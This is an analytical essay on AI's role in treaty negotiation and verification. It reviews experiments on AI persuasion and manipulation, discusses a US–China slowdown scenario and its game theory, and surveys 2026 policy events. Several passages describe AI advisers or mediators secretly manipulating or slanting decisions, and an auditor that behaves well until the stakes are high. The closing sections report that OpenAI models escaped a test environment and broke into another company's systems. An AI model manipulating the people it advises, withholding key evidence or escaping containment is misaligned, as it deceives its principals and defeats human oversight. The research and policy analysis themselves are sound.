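The hardest choice is how much to keep secret. Forethought describes a service that would learn what people want and introduce those who could help each other. Companies and governments can use the data for surveillance if outsiders can see it, but criminals can use the service to find partners if nobody can. Forethought suggests filters to control who sees what, but says it isn't sure how to solve the problem.

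Rival states face the same difficulty, because the tools they need most would also help conspirators. A sealed auditor that reveals only a verdict could confirm that a country had stopped a training run or that a fellow plotter had kept a promise. One possible distinction is that states can publish a treaty while keeping the evidence behind it secret, whereas plotters have to hide the agreement itself. Governments could require operators of confidential mediators and auditors to register the parties and the type of agreement. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but plotters could avoid registration by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

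## The same skills used to manipulate

Even a mediator that works only for law-abiding governments can harm them. To find an agreement, it must understand what each government wants, fears and will accept, and it would need the same knowledge to manipulate them. Suppose a mediator learns that one government fears looking weak before an election. It could suggest signing the treaty in that government's capital, which the other side could easily accept. Or it could persuade the government to give up something valuable in return for the ceremony. An adviser or delegate that knows its principal well has the same power over it.

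### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An AI adviser that lists the likely drawbacks of a six-month pause in AI development is informing its principal. If it argues for the pause and lays out its evidence, it is persuading. If it leaves out a report that the pause's inspections don't work, it is manipulating, even if everything it says is true.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion differs from all of these because it takes options away.

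Harmful manipulation is hard to identify in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to do it. Most experiments measure how much people's opinions change, which doesn't show whether the AI changed them fairly. Checking the accuracy of the AI's claims can partly show whether it did.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the AI moved their opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

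A model's size mattered less for persuasion than its later training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point. The best predictor was the number of checkable claims the AI made, which explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Extra training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so restricting access to the largest models would not contain the ability.

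The most persuasive versions also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

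In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading election candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect was nearly four points on a 100-point scale in the United States, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, and about ten points in the other two countries. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

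*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the AI was less accurate when it supported right-wing positions, even though it was instructed to be truthful. A model can therefore be less accurate when arguing for one side than for the other without anyone intending it.

Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. Roughly 2,200 Americans each described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the AI responded to those reasons with evidence. The effect lasted at least two months.

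*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 people, removing one feature at a time to find out why it worked. The AI was about as effective when people knew its goal, when its answers were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when it had to argue without facts and evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the method to theories that had just appeared after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

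AI now persuades better in writing than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, yet the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

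Most of these effects fade. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Paid conversations and everyday use

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to discuss a political question, which few people choose to do with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group received no persuasion.

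| | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The change of 1 percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did usually saw only a brief mention. Users still rated this chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

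This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it makes secret mass persuasion look much harder than the earlier experiments suggested. However, participants knew they were in a study, and the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained. A company could give stronger instructions, but users would then be more likely to notice.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If accurate arguments persuaded people more than false ones, better AI would gradually favour the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued, on a 100-point scale.

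| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage unless the AI was instructed to be accurate. That instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and hardly affected arguments against one. In about 15% of cases, the AI failed to argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it once it started presenting accurate information. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

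Two other results were more encouraging. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the case against a theory also made people much less willing to post in support of it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post. So people may be less easily led to spread falsehoods publicly than to believe them.

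Developers can therefore give truth an advantage, but that advantage doesn't arise by itself. It may also be smaller in a dispute about a treaty, because fact-checkers can establish whether inspectors found an undeclared data centre, but not whether a pause would delay a medical breakthrough or how much risk is acceptable.

An opposing AI can cancel some of the effect. After the AI promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the correction came immediately. A government answering a false claim would have neither advantage.

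Two equally persuasive AIs can offset each other's influence only if they address the same people. If each rival's AI speaks only to its own public, both publics may come to demand more than the other side can concede, which could prevent a deal.

### What changes when the audience is a government

None of these experiments tested officials deciding on a treaty. Officials have staff who can check claims overnight, colleagues who will argue against them, and instructions that one conversation can't change. They also know more about the subject, but in the contest with expert persuaders, knowledge reduced the AI's lead over humans only a little, from 7.0 points among less-informed people to 5.4 points among better-informed ones.

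Other weaknesses probably do carry over to officials. Participants in the same contest could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, and their sense that the other party had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. An official who has to decide before staff can check anything is in a similar position. In the everyday chatbot study, the main obstacle was that users seldom raised the topic, but that wouldn't protect an official who asks an AI adviser about the treaty every day.

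An AI adviser with a hidden aim could use the same skills to manipulate the people it advises. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed decisions with an AI that was either neutral or secretly trying to steer them towards harmful options. In financial decisions, 62% of people with the manipulative adviser moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. Ministers should be harder to steer because many people are involved in their decisions, but an AI that advises the whole ministry could try to steer all of those people.

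How much people trust an adviser doesn't reliably show how much it influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind changed how much they gave to charity. A government that surveyed its officials about an adviser could overestimate the adviser's influence or fail to notice it.

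An AI mediator can steer a group even if nobody has told it to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and trusted the process more. They also felt more included, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The analysis that found the shifts was exploratory, so the shifts are a reason for caution but not a firm estimate.

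In a negotiation, a shift of that size could turn a 60–40 division of the prize into 65.5–34.5. The second side would then lose more than half of the 10 points it stood to gain over fighting. Both sides would still prefer the deal to a fight, so neither would have an obvious reason to reject it. If a mediator's owner had deliberately slanted it, it could do this in every negotiation.

Opponents of a treaty could also use AI to persuade the public. Suppose half of all voters use a chatbot whose owner secretly uses it to argue against the treaty, and support among them falls by 1 point, as in the field experiment. National support then falls by half a point. If instead 2% of voters have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argues against the treaty, and support among them falls by 21 points, national support falls by about 0.4 points. Either campaign could decide a very close vote but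 not a lopsided one, and an early campaign would probably have lost most of its effect by polling day. An AI company whose products the treaty would restrict would have the motive and the means to run such a campaign.

AI can also influence a debate through the messages it helps people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several companies introduce a slant when they draft or improve texts on contested topics. In its simulations, social networks could amplify that slant enough to shift the whole group's opinion. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be in a real treaty dispute.

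### How well the safeguards work

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that an AI can have instructions to persuade and may select its facts. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning about halved how much the AI changed their opinions. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a lesson of about 15 minutes on how language models learn made people less susceptible to persuasion.

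Yet *Just the Facts* found that people changed their minds about conspiracy theories just as much when they knew the AI's goal. One hopeful explanation is that people who know an AI is meant to persuade them discount one-sided arguments but still respond to strong evidence. But the two studies used different topics and wording, so comparing them doesn't test this directly.

Warnings can also weaken honest advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Opponents of an agreement could therefore weaken a fair mediator by convincing people that it favours the other side.

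An independent test of an AI adviser has to measure its effect on decisions as well as its language. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model change people's minds more often. Results also differed between policy, finance and health, and between countries, so a test on shoppers would be weak evidence of an adviser's effect on diplomats.

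*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics. A tool like this may have nothing to flag if an AI adviser just leaves out an important fact.

Evaluators could test a mediator the same way as an adviser, by swapping the two sides' names. A fair mediator should favour each side equally often. If a mediator favoured its owner in 60% of cases, evaluators would need about 200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the slant. They would have to repeat the test after every update, because later training alone can change how persuasive and accurate a model is. A mediator might also behave well until the stakes were high enough, as a secretly loyal auditor might.

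A government could have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of the same officials. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people and AI models judged disputed factual claims more accurately after such debates than after hearing from a single AI. Human judges were still right only about 70% of the time, and the claims had known answers, unlike many of the questions that decide whether a treaty is worth signing.

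People would have to judge the debates themselves or use a capable AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a ministry would lose much of the benefit if it had a weak model read the debate and report the winner. The debaters also need to be well matched, since a much stronger one might win with the worse case.

Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what an AI says, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask public chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. A government could test its AI advisers the same way and keep every answer for inspectors to read.

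Checking each statement for accuracy would not be enough. When GPT-4o had to be accurate while arguing for conspiracy theories, the most accurate quarter of those conversations still raised belief by about 5 points. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Inspectors would therefore need to see the evidence the adviser had but didn't mention. Inspecting a mediator is harder because its records contain both sides' secrets. The parties could let a sealed AI auditor read the records and report only whether the mediator had treated them alike, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

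More simply, officials can slow the adviser down without anyone else's agreement. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37. A minister could ask for the dozen most important claims in writing and give staff a day to check them. This would also leave out some true evidence, so staff should be free to ask for more.

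## Whether governments would use the tools: the case of a US–China slowdown agreement

A minister who can slow down a persuasive AI adviser can also ignore good advice from an AI. Rival governments could have good tools for checking and negotiating an agreement and still prefer to race. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, follows a US–China agreement from the first proposal to the end of the slowdown. It is detailed enough to show which steps tools help with and which depend on political choice.

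### From a halt in 2029 to a handover in 2040

In the scenario, the United States leads the race in the late 2020s. A series of alarming releases convinces its president that the government can't control AI while the race with China continues, so the president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese leaders also think AI is moving too fast, and they expect to lose the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The AI Futures Project assumed that America would act wisely but tried to make every other country behave realistically.

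The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres where each side can inspect the other's chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips. It estimates that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, though the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

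| Period in the scenario | What the two countries do | The part AI plays |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Halt large-scale AI development for about six months | Its rapid progress frightens leaders into a deal |
| Early 2030s | Train stronger models under a shared limit on capability, which both raise at the same rate | Advises voters and politicians, and watches other AI systems for signs of trouble |
| Mid-2030s | Pause when AI matches the best human experts | Does most of the research on alignment |
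| About 2040 | Give AI the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, while humans still make policy | Refuses to launch missiles for a leader who is attempting a coup |

People trust the AI more at each stage. At first it works inside guarded data centres, where models from other companies and countries monitor it and humans review anything suspicious. It gets control of weapons only after years of alignment research. The AI Futures Project also hopes that reliable AI forecasters will persuade voters and politicians to support difficult policies, but they would do this mostly after the two countries have made the deal.

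The scenario's most unusual rule requires developers to publish almost everything about how they train their models, except the trained parameters. In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project estimates very roughly that 67% of new algorithms would then leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked at sealed sites. It accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and officials who can't share the evidence have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate.

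A recent review of AI companies shows how secrecy can weaken oversight. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, companies could redact what they had told the research organisation METR, so for months only a tiny group there could discuss all the evidence. When more people saw it, they raised many new considerations.

Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them as punishment for cheating. America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada. The chips also stop running unless they receive regular messages from the rival. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

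*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports an estimated 5–20% chance of something like Plan A, and Daniel Kokotajlo adds that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply only about a 3–10% chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

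### A stricter treaty that relies less on AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that could halt progress for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

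Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and rely on intelligence agencies. Plan A proposes publishing much of the research that Scher and colleagues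 want to stop.

The two proposals also differ in how much they depend on AI. Plan A relies on large numbers of AI systems doing research to solve alignment during the slowdown. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Their treaty could work with chip counts, inspectors and spies, but the world would have to do without more capable general AI for much longer.

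Kokotajlo's team worries that such a long halt would break down before anyone had used the time well. But Plan A could make a breakdown more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 in the scenario, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

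Davidson leans towards limiting hardware at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. Scher and colleagues would also let countries keep their chips, and they acknowledge that a country that abandoned their treaty might move quickly.

Scher and colleagues also admit that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They propose starting with modest steps to build confidence, and expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

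### When the leader would rather race

Friedman rejects that expectation, arguing that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Plan A gives China a reason to sign by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these terms also give the US a reason to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as an attempt at containment. Better monitoring can't make an agreement possible if one side finds the division of the benefits unacceptable.

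Some American opponents make the same point more bluntly. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such treaty. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence policy institute, argues that China is behind in important areas, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

A simple calculation shows when a leading state would accept a tie. Suppose the winner of the race gets lasting dominance worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, while a tie is worth 50 to each. If humans lose control of AI during the race, both sides get nothing. If the leader's chance of winning is *p* and the risk of losing control is *r*, racing is worth 100 × *p* × (1 − *r*) to the leader. It prefers the tie only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(2*p*).

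| Leader's chance of winning if humans keep control | Risk of losing control above which it prefers a tie |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

A leader that is 90% sure of winning and puts the risk at 10% values the race at 81 out of 100. It might still accept a settlement that gave it more than a tie would. On the same figures, its rival would get only 9 from racing, so both should accept any split that gives the leader between 81 and 91. But if the rival thinks its own chance of winning is 30% rather than 10%, it will insist on at least 27, and the two demands will add up to 108, more than the 100 available. Even if they agreed on the odds, the rival would have to trust a dominant power to keep giving it the agreed share.

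The first reply to Friedman is that nobody can be very sure of winning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The essay uses China's strengths as an argument against Plan A, since a confident China may see no need for an invasive treaty. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and America would have more. An agreement therefore seems most likely when neither government feels sure it is ahead.

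Fear of losing control could also change a leader's mind. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control in a race. If the risk is above 50%, the leader should prefer a tie however confident it is of winning. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, but in the table's terms, that is enough only if the leader's chance of winning is below about 56%.

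But the table treats extinction as no worse than defeat. If the leader values catastrophe at −400, a race with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth 81 − 40 = 41, so the leader should take the tie. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that governments may still race despite a high chance of catastrophe, because certain defeat looks worse to them.

These comparisons assume that the agreement is safe. If it carried the 15% risk that Kokotajlo gives for Plan A, the tie would be worth only 42.5, and a leader with a 60% chance of winning would prefer the agreement only if they put the risk of racing above 29%, rather than 17%. Leaders must also believe that AI could become this powerful. Most of the disagreement with Krier in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* is about whether it could.

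Verification can help even though it doesn't change how the benefits are divided. Suppose a leader values the race at 45 but thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival would cheat undetected and take everything. The tie is then worth 30, so the leader will refuse it or demand to keep a large lead as insurance. If monitoring cuts that chance to 5%, the tie is worth 47.5 and the leader should accept it. A leader that values the race at 81 would refuse even with perfect monitoring.

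American policy could make a slowdown agreement both easier and harder to reach. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes funding for verification technology, which could let rivals who distrust each other make agreements, and measures to extend the American lead over China. A longer lead would give Washington more bargaining power and more time for safety work, but it would also make winning look more likely and a tie less attractive.

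Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. On this view, the United States could begin without a treaty, but it would risk falling behind if Chinese developers depend less on American progress than he thinks.

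Friedman doubts that the US government could reorganise the country's AI industry quickly even if the president wanted to, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say and companies own the data centres. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June suggest that he may underestimate the government's powers, but suspending two products for a few weeks is far easier than running inspections for a decade under several presidents.

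### Findings that officials can explain away

Even when inspectors find a violation, governments may not act on it. Someone has to decide whether a gap in the records is a bookkeeping error or a secret training run, and officials who want the agreement to survive, or whose own companies are involved, have reasons to choose the harmless explanation. In several of the failures the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works but people respond badly. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve systems whose dangers they underestimate, or a leader decides to race ahead.

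One dispute in the scenario begins in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. The research is public, so experts everywhere notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

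*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a good agreement would include a procedure for settling such disputes, especially when each side can wreck much of the other's economy. Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He said that public research and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation.

Any procedure would have to cope with ambiguous evidence. Radar can detect a missile in flight, but a panel of experts who initially disagree might have to reach agreement before anyone could identify an AI project as dangerous. If an intelligence explosion could finish in two weeks, even a few days of debate might be too long.

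Davidson worries most that a government would recognise the violation and still not carry out its threat. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but America would then destroy China's. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as America by 2040. After these attacks, both countries would be left with older chips in storage, and China would have only a tenth of America's computing power. It would also lose factories and robots that make up most of its economy. A Chinese leader might well prefer to join the race than retaliate, and an American president who expected this would have less to fear from cheating.

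Davidson suggests that as the danger grows, the two countries could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody yet has good reason to trust such an enforcer, and a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

A milder response may be easier to carry out. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A the chips would eventually have software that let either country halt them at any time. The governments could agree in advance to halt a site's chips after a missing record or a blocked inspection, until inspectors had an answer. Officials would have less reason to hesitate, because they could restart the chips the next day. But the governments would still have to agree on which findings justified a halt, and one that wanted to cheat might disable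 the software first.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 4 June, the Anthropic Institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might soon design its own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down itself if others verifiably did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted the company's condition that several leading developers in more than one country would have to take part, and called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

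Critics in both countries questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, accused it of racing ahead while asking the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the statement a publicity move before Anthropic went public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion days before the statement.

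Anthropic's statement fits the argument that verification changes what parties will accept. But a company risks very little by promising to slow down if others do when nobody can check whether the others have.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted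 the ability to pause later rather than a pause now.

The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Scher and colleagues expected people to take the danger more seriously as they understood it better, and the people closest to the technology seemed to be doing so. But they also stood to gain from a slowdown that restricted their competitors, and none of them could commit a government to one.

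In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged all frontier developers to immediately agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. But an agreement among American companies could face antitrust trouble and wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

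In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

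Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators more easily than new competitors can, but the delay could still be useful. The more serious problem for a country that waits alone is losing its lead. If China didn't wait too, a 90-day wait could use up nearly all of America's 93-day public lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, though unreleased models may make the real lead longer. Amodei's plan resembles Kokotajlo's idea of regulating at home first, though its delays are far shorter than Plan A's decade.

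The two governments moved more slowly than the companies. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them. But they had earlier commitments to build on. According to *MAD problem*, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, would control nuclear warheads, and Trump and Xi had promised to work together on AI at a 2025 meeting in South Korea. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

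Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

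None of the measures described in these accounts limits training, counts chips or lets inspectors into a data centre. A rule about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. The incident channel is a much smaller commitment, but each government can at least see whether the other uses it the next time an AI system breaks out of a company's network.
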